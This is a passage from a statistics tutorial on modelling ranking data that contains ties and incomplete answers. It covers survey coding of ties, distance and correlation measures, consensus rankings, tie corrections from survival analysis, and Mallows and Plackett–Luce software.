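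Asking people to pay for a coin toss relies on similar reasoning. Ong and Qiu (2023), in *Paying for randomization and indecisiveness*, used a game in which one player proposes how to split €20 and the receiver accepts or rejects the offer. If the receiver rejects it, both get nothing. Receivers first accepted or rejected each possible offer, then could set a probability of accepting it, and finally stated how much they would pay, up to €2, to use that probability instead of their first answer. On standard theories, a receiver with complete preferences is indifferent at one offer at most and never pays to randomise. However, 86.5% of receivers randomised on two or more offers, and 66% of those who randomised would pay for it.

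Payment makes indifference an unlikely explanation, but it does not prove indecision, because a person with complete preferences may want to hedge. Halevy and colleagues tried to separate hedging from indecision by having people bet on which of two shapes was larger, with the option of mixing the bets. People also stated, as a single number or a range, the chance of winning they considered as good as each bet. Many answers fitted the standard theory of complete preferences. The rest often could not be reconciled even with very flexible theories that allow hedging.

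These experiments give good reason to code "cannot compare" separately, but they don't show how common that response is in ranking surveys. Ong and Qiu chose a game that sets money against fairness, so a high rate of indecision is unsurprising. The 12% for pairs of gift-card bundles comes from a task more like a consumer survey, but the data are from one university town.

### Some people declare ties more readily

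The number of ties also depends on who is answering. In the line experiment, 21 of the 113 people never took the coin toss, while the heaviest user took it in 29 of 60 trials. The 21 heaviest users produced 52% of all the ties. Risk-averse people used the toss more, as did people who thought it tended to favour the longer line, though neither risk aversion nor that belief has anything to do with how similar two lines are.

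Gerasimou's participants varied just as widely. About half of those who could delay choosing never did, and one person delayed on 42 of the 50 menus. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), people who sometimes delayed scored higher on a questionnaire about indecisiveness.

These habits mostly change the total number of ties if every assessor judges the same pairs. When assessors judge different pairs, the habits can distort the results, because a pair that happens to go to frequent tie users will look closer than it is. The analyst can let the model's tie-prevalence parameter, which sets how common ties are, vary between assessors. If each person gives only a few answers, it is simpler to assign pairs at random and check whether the result depends on the heaviest tie users.

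### Where an answer stops

Truncation is informative when the point at which people stop ranking depends on their preferences. Someone may rank only the items she likes, or only those she knows. Marcus (2013), in *Comparison of Heterogeneous Probability Models for Ranking Data*, reports that 64% of the 15,449 voters in one American Psychological Association election ranked only some of the five candidates. He describes two ways to code the unranked candidates. Baggerly treats them as tied for last place, while Emond and Mason enter a zero for any pair that includes one, meaning that the voter gave no information about that pair.

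The choice can reverse a result. Suppose 100 people receive a list of four items, and 70 answer a | b and stop, 24 answer c | a | b | d, and 6 answer a | b | c | d.

| Coding of unranked items | Prefer b to c | Prefer c to b | Tie c with d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied last | 76 | 24 | 70 |
| No information | 6 | 24 | 0 |

The rankings alone do not show whether the 70 left c out because they had never tried it or because they disliked it. If they had never tried it, coding c as last is a mistake that hides its four-to-one lead over b among those who ranked both. If they had tried it and disliked it, the 76-to-24 result is right, and dropping their answers leaves a sample made up mostly of people who like c.

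The 70 ties between c and d are suspect in both cases. A model that treats them as equal preference would place c and d close together, even though all 30 people who ranked both preferred c.

Habits can also bias the result if they are correlated with preferences. For example, people who enjoy filling in long lists may tend to prefer c to d, while those who stop before ranking either would have preferred d. All the evidence on that pair then comes from the first group. Adding up the probabilities of the compatible orders does not correct this, because the model fills in the missing preferences using the answers of people who ranked the pair.

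### Question wordings and a coding procedure

For a single pair, a survey can ask "Which would you rather have?" and offer these answers:

| Answer | Code |
|---|---|
| Squid | squid preferred |
| Tuna roll | tuna roll preferred |
| I'd be equally happy with either | equal |
| I can't tell the difference between them | no difference noticed |
| I can't decide, because each is better in some ways | cannot compare |
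| I don't know one or both of them well enough | not considered, with a follow-up asking which |

These answers suit the follow-up question about two randomly chosen middle items. A pilot should check that respondents read "equally happy" and "can't decide" differently, for example by offering a small discount on each item in turn, large enough to matter to people on its own.

When someone stops ranking early, the survey can ask "Which best describes the items you left out?"

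- "I like them all about equally." Code them as equal.
- "I don't like any of them." Place them below the ranked items, with no order among themselves.
- "I don't know them well enough." Code them as not considered.
- "I do have an order, but I'd rather not continue." Place them below the ranked items and record that an order exists.

Some respondents will have left out different items for different reasons, so it helps if they marked unfamiliar items before ranking. The analyst can then code the answers as follows.

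1. Keep the original answers unchanged, with the wording of the question and the items each person saw.
2. Give every unordered pair one of the five codes in the first table. If the reason is unknown, enter "reason unknown" instead of guessing.
3. Before turning pairwise answers into ordered groups, check every set of three items. If any set fails, keep the answers as pairs.
4. Count how many ties each assessor gave and where she stopped, and see whether either count is related to her stated preferences.
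5. Build a separate file for each model. Convert "equal" to a tie, but do not automatically do the same with "cannot compare". Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, argue that any rule for turning such answers into a complete ranking involves a value judgement, so the analyst should state the rule.
6. Where the reason for an unranked item is unknown, run the analysis once with such items tied last and once with them left out. If two items change places, report both results.

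## Measuring agreement between rankings that contain ties

The Kendall distance measures how far apart two strict rankings are by counting the pairs of items they put in opposite order. This count leaves out pairs that one assessor orders and another ties. The analyst can treat such a pair as agreement, half a disagreement or a full disagreement. This choice affects how similar two assessors look and how many ties appear in the consensus ranking.

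Take the answers a | b, c | d and b | a | c, d:

| Pair | First answer | Second answer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | a ahead | b ahead | reversed |
| a, c | a ahead | a ahead | same order |
| a, d | a ahead | a ahead | same order |
| b, c | tie | b ahead | tie in the first only |
| b, d | b ahead | b ahead | same order |
| c, d | c ahead | tie | tie in the second only |

C is the number of pairs in the same order in both answers (3), and D is the number in reversed order (1). T₁ is the number of pairs tied only in the first answer (1), T₂ the number tied only in the second (1), and T₁₂ the number tied in both (0).

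### One comparison, several results

Fagin and co-authors proposed an adjustable penalty p, between 0 and 1, for a tie that appears in only one of the two rankings. Bansal and Fernández-Baca (2008), in *Computing Distances Between Partial Rankings*, write the distance as

$$K^{(p)}=D+p\,(T_1+T_2).$$

The two answers are therefore 1 apart if p = 0, 2 apart if p = 1/2 and 3 apart if p = 1.

The older Kemeny–Snell distance scores each pair +1, −1 or 0, depending on whether an item is ahead, behind or level, and adds up the differences between the two assessors' scores. A reversed pair costs 2 and a one-sided tie costs 1:

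$$d_{KS}=2D+T_1+T_2=4.$$

This is K(1/2) in different units. For strict rankings it is twice the Kendall distance, which matters when comparing published values.

The Hausdorff distance, which Critchlow applied to partial rankings, starts from the compatible orders instead. Each answer in the example has two, and the Kendall distances between them are:

| | b \| a \| c \| d | b \| a \| d \| c |
|---|---|---|
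| a \| b \| c \| d | 1 | 2 |
| a \| c \| b \| d | 2 | 3 |

Each of the four orders has a distance to the nearest order from the other ranking. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these four distances, here 2. Bansal and Fernández-Baca give it as D + max(T₁, T₂), which can be computed without listing the orders.

The smallest entry in the same small table equals K(0), which *Partial order similarity based on mutual information* (2016) calls the nearest-neighbour version of the distance. The average entry is 2, which equals K(1/2), and the largest is 3, which equals K(1). The average and maximum match K(1/2) and K(1) only because no pair is tied in both answers. Each shared tie would add 1/2 to the average and 1 to the maximum, but nothing to K(p).

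K(1/2) and the Hausdorff distance are equal here because each answer has one tie that the other lacks. Comparing a strict ranking of four items with a ranking that ties all four gives K(1/2) = 3 and a Hausdorff distance of 6. The two measures never differ by more than this factor of two. *Comparing and aggregating rankings with ties* proves similar bounds for several other measures. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (2023) uses an averaged Hausdorff distance. Averaging the two one-sided distances, D + T₁ and D + T₂, gives K(1/2).

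Kendall's tau-b and Emond and Mason's tau-x are correlations, so higher values mean closer agreement. In terms of the counts above, tau-b is

$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_1)(C+D+T_2)}}=\frac{2}{\sqrt{5\times5}}=0.4.$$

Each bracket is the number of pairs that one of the assessors put in order. Emond and Mason changed the scoring so that a tie counts as +1 in both directions instead of 0. For n items this gives

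$$\tau_x=\frac{C+T_{12}-D}{n(n-1)/2}=1-\frac{2\,d_{KS}}{n(n-1)}=\frac{2}{6}=\frac13.$$

The numerators are equal in this example, and the results differ because tau-b divides by 5 and tau-x by all 6 pairs.

| Measure | Cost of a reversed pair | Cost of a one-sided tie | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| K(0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| K(1/2) | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| K(1) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Hausdorff | 1 | 1, but only for the answer with more of them | 2 |
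| Kemeny–Snell | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| tau-b | lowers the numerator | raises the denominator | 0.4 |
| tau-x | lowers the numerator | adds nothing to the numerator | 1/3 |

Shared ties can make the two correlations differ far more. Suppose two people each name only a favourite out of ten items, and they name different ones. They order one pair in opposite ways, only one of them ties each of 16 other pairs, and both tie the remaining 28. Tau-b is −1/9, or −0.11. Tau-x is (28 − 1)/45, or 0.60, which looks like substantial agreement even though they chose different favourites. That value is defensible if they find the other items equally good, but it is an artefact of the coding if nobody asked them about those items. Averaging the ordinary Kendall correlation over all the compatible orders gives −1/45, or −0.02, which better reflects how little we learn from the two answers.

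### Where the measures break down

Tau-b is undefined when either assessor ties every item, because the formula becomes 0/0. An analyst using tau-b to search for the best consensus therefore can't score the ranking that ties all the items.

Subtracting tau-b from 1 does not give a proper distance, or metric, because the result can violate the triangle inequality, under which a route through a third ranking is never shorter than the direct route. Marcus gives a counterexample from Emond and Mason. The distance from a, b | c to a | c | b is 1.00, but the route through a | b | c has length 0.18 + 0.67 = 0.85. With the Kemeny–Snell distance, both routes have length 3.

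Penalties below 1/2 also violate the triangle inequality. The rankings a | b and b | a are 1 apart, but the path through the tie has length 2p, which is less than 1. *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance* (2019) restates the general result of Fagin and co-authors that K(p) is a metric for p from 1/2 to 1, a "near metric" for smaller positive values, and not a distance when p = 0. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, explain that such near-metrics satisfy a relaxed triangle inequality and stay within constant multiples of a true metric. Under K(1/4), for example, the distance between two rankings is at most twice the length of any path between them through other rankings.

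The failure at p = 0 matters in practice because a consensus that ties every item has distance 0 from every answer, however much the assessors disagree. This happens even under the sensible reading of K(0) that *Comparing and Aggregating Partial Orders with Kendall Tau Distances* assumes, in which an assessor accepts any order that doesn't contradict her stated preferences.

Other penalties below 1/2 favour ties less strongly. If all answers are strict, tying a pair adds p to the average distance per assessor, while ordering it with the majority adds the minority's share. Under K(1/4), a tie therefore gives the smaller distance unless at least three-quarters of the assessors agree on the order, provided the pair can be considered alone. An analyst could choose p to set such a threshold, but she should say so, because the ties would then depend on her choice as much as on the data.

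### The median ranking with ties

The median ranking under the Kemeny rule minimises the total Kemeny–Snell distance to the assessors' answers. It never needs to contain ties if all the answers are strict, as in the 51-to-49 example, but it may need to if some answers contain ties.

Kawashima and Sukegawa (2026), in *Condorcet-type properties of the linear ordering problem with ties*, give each pair of items three weights. The weight for ranking a ahead of b is the number of assessors who prefer a minus the number who prefer b. The weight for the opposite order is the negative of that, and the weight for a tie is the number of assessors who tied the pair. The median ranking has the largest total weight, so for a pair considered alone, a tie is best when the leading item's margin is smaller than the number of ties.

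Suppose 40 assessors prefer a, 25 prefer b and 35 tie them. The margin of 15 is well below the 35 ties. The total distance is 2 × 25 + 35 = 85 with a ahead, 40 + 25 = 65 with a tie and 2 × 40 + 35 = 115 with b ahead, so the tie wins. The penalty again affects the answer, because under K(1) the total is 25 + 35 = 60 with a ahead and 65 with a tie, so a wins. Romano and colleagues warn that some methods published as "rank aggregation with ties" use K(1), which is not the Kemeny distance.

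The Kemeny rule can also tie everything. Romano and colleagues analysed the bids of 201 reviewers on 613 papers submitted to AAMAS 2015, a conference on software agents. Each reviewer placed every paper under yes, maybe, no answer or no. Most papers got no answer from most reviewers, so for every pair of papers a tie is closer to the bids overall than either order, and the only median ranking ties all 613. This ranking correctly minimises the total distance to the bids, but it is useless for assigning reviewers or finding popular papers. The result also depends on coding "no answer" as a separate category between maybe and no, with all the papers in it tied.

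One remedy is to restrict the tie pattern of the consensus ranking. Romano and colleagues search for the best top-k ranking, or the best ranking with a given number of groups or given group sizes. For the AAMAS bids, they found provably optimal top-5 and top-10 lists in under a tenth of a second. Such a list shows which papers reviewers wanted most, but the restriction creates the one large tied group at the bottom, so that group is not evidence that reviewers found those papers equal.

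The previous section described two ways to code items an assessor left unranked: tying them in last place, or leaving out every pair that includes one. Romano and colleagues compare these with a third, which puts unranked items below ranked ones but leaves out pairs in which both are unranked. If the consensus can't contain ties, the third method gives the same median as tying unranked items last. If ties are allowed, tying unranked items last favours a consensus that ties items few people ranked. In a 2001 Eurobarometer survey, 12,765 people ranked the three of seven sources they would most trust to explain a disaster. Leaving out pairs of unchosen sources gives a three-group consensus with scientists, environmental associations and doctors at the top, and companies alone at the bottom. Tying the unchosen sources puts companies in last place with journalists, consumer organisations and government,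 which hides the public's particular distrust of companies.

The effect is larger for film ratings. In a set of a million ratings of 3,706 films on the MovieLens site, leaving out unrated films gives a top ten led by *The Godfather*. Tying unrated films last gives the ten films with the most ratings, led by *American Beauty*, so the ranking measures popularity rather than quality. The two lists share only four films.

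Tau-x can also be misleading with such sparse data because it divides by all pairs, including those left out. The average for the *Godfather* list is only 0.0014, but dividing by the pairs counted gives 0.30. In *A New Correlation Coefficient for Comparing and Aggregating Non-strict and Incomplete Rankings*, Escobedo, Yoo and Skolfield (2018) generalise Kendall's coefficient to answers with both ties and missing items.

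### Searching for the best groups

Choosing the best option for each pair separately may not produce a ranking. Majorities can prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, and finding the best ranking then means choosing which majority to override. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the optimum, even for the strict version of the problem with only four assessors.

Kawashima and Sukegawa show how to settle some pairs in advance. An arrow runs from each item to every item it should precede when the pair is considered alone. Arrows run both ways when a tie is best or when two of the three options are equally good, and there is no arrow when all three are equally good. Items that can reach each other along the arrows form a block. Every optimal ranking follows the arrows between blocks. If a tie is at least as good as either order for every pair inside a block, some optimal ranking ties the whole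 block, and every optimal ranking ties the pairs in that block for which a tie is strictly best.

Exact methods can now handle many more items. *Accurate algorithms for identifying the median ranking* (2015) puts the practical limit of Emond and Mason's original search at about 20 items. Romano and colleagues now use integer programming, with a yes/no variable for each ordered pair of items, and add constraints against cycles only when a trial solution violates them. Their method found a solution and proved it optimal for 170 items in 71 seconds, and for 351 items in 37 minutes.

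BOLT is a faster method for larger problems, but it comes without a guarantee. It starts from several rough rankings and moves one item at a time, either to a place of its own or into an existing group. It then keeps the items in their current order and finds the best places to divide them into groups. It builds the best division of a long list from the best divisions of its shorter beginnings, so it doesn't need to try every tie pattern.

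| Test | Result for BOLT |
|---|---|
| 83 real and simulated problems with a known optimum | found 72 optima; a pivot method, taking the best of 100 runs, found 17 |
| 733 simulated problems with ties and a known optimum | found 433 optima |
| 85 real data sets with up to 2,819 items | beat the best published result of a rival method on 75 and matched it on 10, in at most 142 seconds each |
| 229 universities ranked by 10 assessors | missed the optimum by 2 units of distance in 0.56 seconds; a rival, SIgFUR, reached it in 2.4 hours |

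(Part of the last difference in speed comes from the programming languages.)

How often BOLT finds the optimum depends heavily on how much the assessors agree. In the simulations, it found 99% of the optima with 50 items and fairly similar assessors, but only 7% with 100 items and nearly random ones. The loss in average tau-x was tiny in both cases, but a tiny loss can still mean a visibly different ranking. In a study where nine people sorted 33 statements into columns of fixed size, BOLT's consensus had an average tau-x of 0.2458 with the participants, against 0.2471 for the optimum, yet the tau-x between the two consensus rankings was only 0.875. For problems of this size, the exact method is worth the five minutes it needed.

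The optimal bucket order, which tied the pair in the 51-to-49 example, requires a different search. For a single pair, it ties the items whenever the fraction of assessors who prefer one of them lies between 1/4 and 3/4, so even a 70-to-30 majority can produce a tie. Gionis and colleagues' 2006 pivot method picks one item, places the items that clearly beat it in front and those that clearly lose to it behind, and groups the rest with it. It then repeats this within the front and back groups. Aledo and colleagues have since developed better heuristics and an exact formulation. A tied group in such a solution is best read as a lack of large majorities among its items.

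### Matching the measure to the meaning of a tie

The codes from the previous section point to different measures:

| What the tie means | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|
| The items are equally good | Kemeny–Snell distance, or tau-x for a correlation |
| The assessor noticed no difference | K(1/2), computed on the pairs without merging them into groups |
| She cannot compare the items | leave the pair out, and report how many pairs this removes |
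| She did not consider one of them | leave out every pair that includes that item |
| Nobody asked for the order | the average over compatible orders, with the smallest and largest possible distance |

When ties express genuine indifference, it is reasonable to count a pair tied in only one of the two rankings as half a disagreement, since a ranking that ties a and b is then midway between one that puts a first and one that puts b first. Half is also the smallest penalty that satisfies the triangle inequality. Tau-b can still describe the association between two rankings when shared ties should not count as agreement, but it is a poor basis for a consensus ranking.

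When a tie hides an unknown order, the Hausdorff distance can be smaller than the largest possible distance between the assessors' full orders, though it is easily mistaken for that maximum. In the four-item example it is 2, but the full orders could be 3 apart. An analyst who wants a safe upper limit should count every pair that is reversed or that either assessor tied. Here that limit is 3, so the full range is 1 to 3.

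A distance used within a model also has to suit what the model treats as tied. For example, Piancastelli and Friel use distances between ordered clusters because in their model only the consensus ranking contains ties. For ordinary comparisons of tied rankings, D'Ambrosio's *tau_x* documents functions in the R package *ConsRank* for tau-x and the Kemeny distance.

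## Fitting strict models when a tie hides an unknown order

If nobody asked an assessor about the middle of her list, a strict model can still use her answer by adding up the probabilities of its compatible orders:

$$P(\text{answer})=\sum_{r\ \text{compatible}}P(r).$$

### Top-k answers: the product stops

Take four items A, B, C and D with worths 4, 2, 2 and 1. An assessor ranks A first and B second and then stops. The Plackett–Luce product stops when she does, as in the earlier top-k example, so her answer has probability 4/9 × 2/5 = 0.178. The probabilities of all the ways to finish the ranking add up to one, so for k ranked items out of n the product has only k factors:

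$$P(i_1\mid\dots\mid i_k\mid\text{rest})=\prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{w_{i_j}}{w_{i_j}+w_{i_{j+1}}+\dots+w_{i_n}}.$$

The unranked items stay in every denominator because the assessor passed them over. If she had seen only A and B, the probability of the same two-item list would be 4/6 = 0.667. Turner and colleagues note that software tends to support only one of these cases, so an analyst who picks the wrong package can fit the wrong likelihood without warning.

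### Top/bottom answers: the middle must be summed out

Now suppose that she names A as best and D as worst, so her answer is A | B, C | D. The product can't stop after A, because D's last place is also part of the answer. The two compatible orders each have probability 4/9 × 2/5 × 2/3, and together they give

$$\frac49\times\left(\frac25\times\frac23+\frac25\times\frac23\right)=\frac49\times\frac8{15}=0.237.$$

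The 8/15 is the probability that B and C both come ahead of D, in either order. Ma, Yi and colleagues (2020) show in *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference* that the probability of any tied ranking is a product of such factors, one for each group except the last. Each factor is the probability that all the group's items come ahead of everything below them. An answer with tie pattern (3, 5, 2) has 1,440 compatible orders, but computing its two factors takes only 3! + 5! = 126 terms.

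One large group is still a problem. The pattern (1, 8, 1) needs 40,320 terms for each answer, and a group of 20 would need more than 10¹⁸. Ma and colleagues avoid the sum with an integral, which is easiest to derive from the race described earlier, where each item's finishing time is exponential. Let W be the total worth of the items below the group. The first of those lower items finishes after time t with probability u = e^(−Wt), and an item of worth w has finished by time t with probability 1 − e^(−wt), which equals 1 − u^(w/W). The whole group has to finish before the first lower item does, so

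$$P(\text{group ahead of the rest})=\int_0^1\prod_{i\in\text{group}}\left(1-u^{\,w_i/W}\right)du.$$

For B and C ahead of D, this is the integral of (1 − u²)², or 1 − 2/3 + 1/5 = 8/15, as before. For a middle group of eight, multiplying out the brackets gives 256 terms to integrate. For larger groups, Ma and colleagues integrate numerically, and the computation grows with the cube of the group size instead of its factorial. They used the method to train neural networks that rank up to about a million items, where the data record only which items are relevant, not their order.

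### Breslow and Efron: approximations from survival analysis

The same sum arose decades ago in medical statistics. The Cox model, from 1972, describes which patients have an event, such as a relapse, sooner than others. At each event, the probability that it happens to a given patient is that patient's risk score divided by the total score of everyone still at risk. *Efficient Bayesian Inference in the Cox Model via Rank-Ordered Likelihood* (Ohigashi, Orihara and Sugasawa, 2026) shows that this has the same form as a Plackett–Luce choice, with patients as items and risk scores as worths. Two patients with the same recorded event date are therefore like two items with no recorded order.

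*An Accurate Computational Approach for Partial Likelihood Using Poisson-Binomial Distributions* (Cho, Hong and Du, 2025) describes the usual corrections for such ties. Kalbfleisch and Prentice average over all orders of the tied patients, which gives the exact sum above divided by the number of orders. Breslow's method keeps the denominator fixed, as if each tied patient were still at risk after her own event. Efron's method reduces the denominator at each step by the average score of the tied patients. Cox's correction compares the tied set with every other set of the same size.

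For the stage that takes B and C, when B, C and D remain, the results are:

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sum over orders | 2/5 × 2/3 + 2/5 × 2/3 | 0.533 |
| Breslow | 2! × (2 × 2)/(5 × 5) | 0.32 |
| Efron | 2! × (2 × 2)/(5 × 3) | 0.533 |
| Cox | (2 × 2)/(2 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 1) | 0.5 |

Published versions of Breslow's and Efron's formulas usually omit the factor 2!. The omission doesn't affect the estimated worths, but the factor is needed here to compare the formulas with a probability. Cox's version is meant for events that really happen at the same moment, not for ties that hide an unknown order. Survival software sometimes labels it "exact", which is easy to misread.

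Efron's result is exact here because B and C have the same worth, so the denominator drops from 5 to 3 whichever goes first. If B had worth 3 and C had worth 1, the denominator would drop to 2 if B went first and to 4 if C did. The exact sum would be 0.45. Efron's method would use the average drop and give 0.40, and Breslow's would give 0.24. With the factorial included, Efron's value is never above the exact one and matches it only when all the tied items have equal worths. Breslow's value is lower than Efron's.

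A probability that is too low matters only if it changes the estimates, and it does. Suppose a very large number of assessors follow Plackett–Luce with worths 3, 2 and 1 for a, b and c, and each names her two favourites without ordering them. Fitting their answers gives these worths, scaled so that c has worth 1:

| Method | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sum | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1 |
| Efron | 2.46 | 2.02 | 1 |
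| Breslow | 2.04 | 1.76 | 1 |

Breslow pulls the worths together, and collecting more answers doesn't help.

In a medical study the error is often harmless. If two patients tie among 100 with equal scores, Breslow's value is only 1% too low. The error can be much larger in rankings, because a tied group can be most of the list. When the middle eight of nine remaining items tie and all nine have equal worths, the exact probability is 1/9, and Breslow's value is about 1/119 of that. In simulations, Ma and colleagues recovered the true worths better with their integral than with a lower bound equal to Breslow's formula times the factorial. Cho and colleagues also found larger errors from the standard corrections in survival data with many ties or widely varying risk scores. Ohigashi and colleagues use Breslow in one of their two new methods for survival data, where it performed stably, but that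 is weak support for using it on a ranking with a large unordered middle. For ten items, the exact calculation is fast enough that there is little reason to approximate.

### Top-down and bottom-up models disagree

Plackett–Luce builds a ranking from the top. An analyst could equally build it from the bottom, using the 1/w shortcut for worst choices at every step. For A | B, C | D this gives 0.237 again, but only because the worths 4, 2, 2 and 1 are symmetric: A is twice as strong as the middle items and D is half as strong. The models differ on each end of the list taken separately:

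| Event | Built from the top | Built from the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| A comes first | 44% | 51% |
| D comes last | 51% | 44% |

So the usual model implies that people agree more about this worst item than about this best one, and the reversed model implies the opposite.

Choosing other parameters for the bottom-up model doesn't remove the conflict. With worths 3, 2 and 1, the top-down model puts a, b and c last in 15%, 27% and 58% of answers. Among the answers with c last, the top-down model puts a ahead of b in 57%. A bottom-up model that matches the three last-place shares would put a ahead of b in 64% of them.

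With top-k answers, the bottom of the list is never observed, so an analyst may not notice the difference between modelling a ranking from the top down and from the bottom up. Top/bottom answers record both ends, and the choice of direction can change the estimates. Henderson fits a reversed version of his model by reversing the rankings and running the same program, which also works for Plackett–Luce. Both versions have the same number of parameters, so their maximised likelihoods can be compared directly. If the two versions fit about equally well but put two items in different orders, an analyst can't tell from the data which item the group prefers.

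A hybrid model also needs no sum. The assessor picks her best items from the top, then her worst from what remains, with probability proportional to 1/w. The product includes only these choices, so A | B, C | D has probability 4/9 × 1/2 = 0.222. The hybrid is convenient, but it is a third model, and its estimates will differ somewhat from those of the other two.

### Filling in the missing order in a Mallows model

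With the Kendall distance, a Mallows model handles tied groups more easily than Plackett–Luce does. Pairs from different groups have a fixed order, and pairs within a group can take any order. If K is the number of fixed pairs that contradict the consensus, and the groups have sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, the sum becomes

$$P(\text{answer})=e^{-\alpha K}\,\frac{\psi_{n_1}(\alpha)\,\psi_{n_2}(\alpha)\cdots}{\psi_n(\alpha)},$$

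where ψₘ is the denominator given earlier, for m items. With consensus A | B | C | D and e^(−α) = 1/2, the answer A | B, C | D has probability 1.5/4.92 = 0.305. The pattern (1, 8, 1) is no harder.

This shortcut fails for most other distances, and for assessors who saw only some of the items. An unseen item can go anywhere, and its position affects the distance. Feng and Tang (2022), in *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices*, keep the sum simple by changing the distance. Theirs counts only neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, with more weight near the top. If q is the factor by which each extra unit of distance reduces the probability, the chance that someone picks the i-th best of M displayed items is

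$$\frac{q^{\,i-1}}{1+q+\dots+q^{M-1}}.$$

The model predicted choices well in their sushi data, especially when people had seen only a few different sets of items. But its distance has odd consequences. Swapping the top two items in a | b | c gives a ranking at distance 2, while moving the favourite to last place gives one at distance only 1. If q = 1/2, a beats b and c with the same probability, 2/3, whereas the ordinary Mallows model gives 16/21 for a over c.

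The more general approach is data augmentation, in which a program repeatedly fills in the missing order and re-estimates the model. Vitelli and colleagues do this with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that draws a long series of random values whose frequencies approximate the probabilities being estimated. For top-k answers, the procedure is as follows.

1. Give each assessor a full ranking by placing her unranked items at random in the positions she left open.
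2. Propose a small change to the consensus: pick an item, move it a few places, and shift the items in between. Accept or reject the change according to how it affects the total distance to the filled-in rankings.
3. Update α in a similar way.
4. For each assessor, propose a new random order for her unranked items, keeping her stated ranks. If r is her current full ranking, r′ the proposed one and ρ the consensus, accept with probability

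$$\min\left\{1,\;e^{-\alpha\,[d(r',\rho)-d(r,\rho)]}\right\}.$$

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many thousands of times, discard the early rounds, and summarise the rest.

Step 4 makes the fill-ins follow the model's probabilities. For the answer A | B, C | D and the same consensus as above, the program always accepts a move from A | C | B | D to A | B | C | D, and accepts the reverse move half the time. In the long run it fills in B ahead of C in two-thirds of the rounds, as the model predicts. The uncertainty about the consensus then includes the uncertainty about her order.

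Large gaps slow this step down. With eight unordered items and e^(−α) = 1/2, a typical fill-in orders about five pairs differently from the consensus and a random proposal about 14, so the program would accept such a proposal once in 512 attempts. For pairwise answers, Vitelli and colleagues instead move one item at a time between the limits set by the assessor's stated preferences.

They also tested how well the filled-in orders predict missing preferences. They simulated 200 assessors in three groups with different tastes, each comparing about 20 of the 105 possible pairs of 15 items. The program predicted 79% of the missing preferences correctly, and 77% when each assessor compared about half as many pairs. Predictions given a probability of 70–75% were right 73% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable because the simulated assessors followed a Mallows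 model, had no ties, and left pairs out at random.

### Items that nobody ranked

A long list usually includes items that appear in nobody's top k. Vitelli and colleagues prove that leaving these items out of a Mallows analysis doesn't change the most probable consensus order of the others. At least one of the most probable consensus rankings puts every item that anyone ranked ahead of every item that nobody ranked. The result holds for the Kendall distance, the footrule (the sum of the differences in rank) and the Spearman distance (the sum of their squares), as long as all consensus rankings are equally likely in advance.

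This is useful when the full list is huge or even unknown. But it covers only the most probable consensus, so the estimate of α and the probabilities of other rankings can still change. It applies to top-k answers, where an unranked item is known to be below the ranked ones. In top/bottom data, an item that nobody named at either end belongs in the middle, ahead of the items people put last, so dropping it would discard that information.

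In Plackett–Luce, an item that nobody ranks in a top-k survey appears only in the denominators of the likelihood. The fit improves as the item's worth shrinks, so its estimate goes to zero, and the other estimates are the same as if it had never been listed. If two items both get estimates of zero this way, that isn't evidence that people find them equally good. Some packages avoid such extreme estimates by adding prior information. *PlackettLuce*, for example, adds a few artificial comparisons with an imaginary item.

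### Current software

*BayesMallows* (Sørensen, Crispino and colleagues, 2020) describes an R package that carries out the augmentation above with any of six distances. The package also accepts contradictory pairwise answers, by estimating a probability below one half that an assessor errs in any one comparison.

*MSmix*, the package by Crispino and colleagues that accepts gaps anywhere, uses the Spearman distance. For full rankings from a single group, the best consensus under this distance is the order of the items' average ranks, so fitting is fast. With incomplete rankings, the program alternates between filling in the gaps and updating the estimates. It can list every compatible order when a ranking has up to ten gaps. With more gaps, it draws random completions from the current model.

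| Package | Model | Incomplete answers it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| *BayesMallows* | Mallows, six distances | top-k, subsets, pairwise preferences |
| *MSmix* | Mallows, Spearman distance | missing ranks in any position, no ties |
| *ROlogit* | Plackett–Luce, fitted as a Cox model | top-k, and ties as unknown orders |
| *PLMIX*, *mixedMem* | Plackett–Luce | top-k, no ties |
| *choix* | Plackett–Luce | subsets, no ties |
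| *hyper2* | Plackett–Luce | top-k and subsets, no ties |
| *PlackettLuce* | Plackett–Luce extended to ties | subsets, and ties as real outcomes |

(The entries for Plackett–Luce software come from Turner and colleagues' comparison, and newer versions may accept more.)

How the data are entered matters as much as the choice of package. In *MSmix*, an answer that gives the best three and worst two of ten items is entered as ranks 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10 with five gaps, which records it exactly. Sorting the ten items into liked, neutral and disliked would leave ten gaps, and the information that the liked items rank highest would be lost. In *BayesMallows*, the analyst can keep all the information in the sorted answer by entering it as pairwise preferences, with each liked item ahead of each neutral one and each neutral item ahead of each disliked one. *PlackettLuce* gives a tie its own probability,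 so entering an unknown order as a tie would treat it as indifference.

### What tie-breaking costs, and what no strict model can predict

The quickest way to use a strict model is to break every tie at random and fit the result as if people had given full rankings, but this adds invented answers to the data. Suppose again that a very large number of assessors follow worths of 3, 2 and 1, but each names only a favourite. Stopping the product after one choice recovers 3 : 2 : 1. Ordering the other two items by coin toss and fitting full rankings gives about 1.8 : 1.3 : 1. Repeating the coin tosses and averaging the estimates reduces the random variation from a single draw but does not remove this bias.

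Re-drawing the order inside the fitting program avoids the bias if the draws follow the model, as they do in step 4. Vitelli and colleagues describe picking a preference at random in each round for pairs that an assessor explicitly ties, but their experiments included no ties and so don't test how well this works. Henderson adds that the program has to explore all the orders within each tied group, which can take prohibitively long when groups are large.

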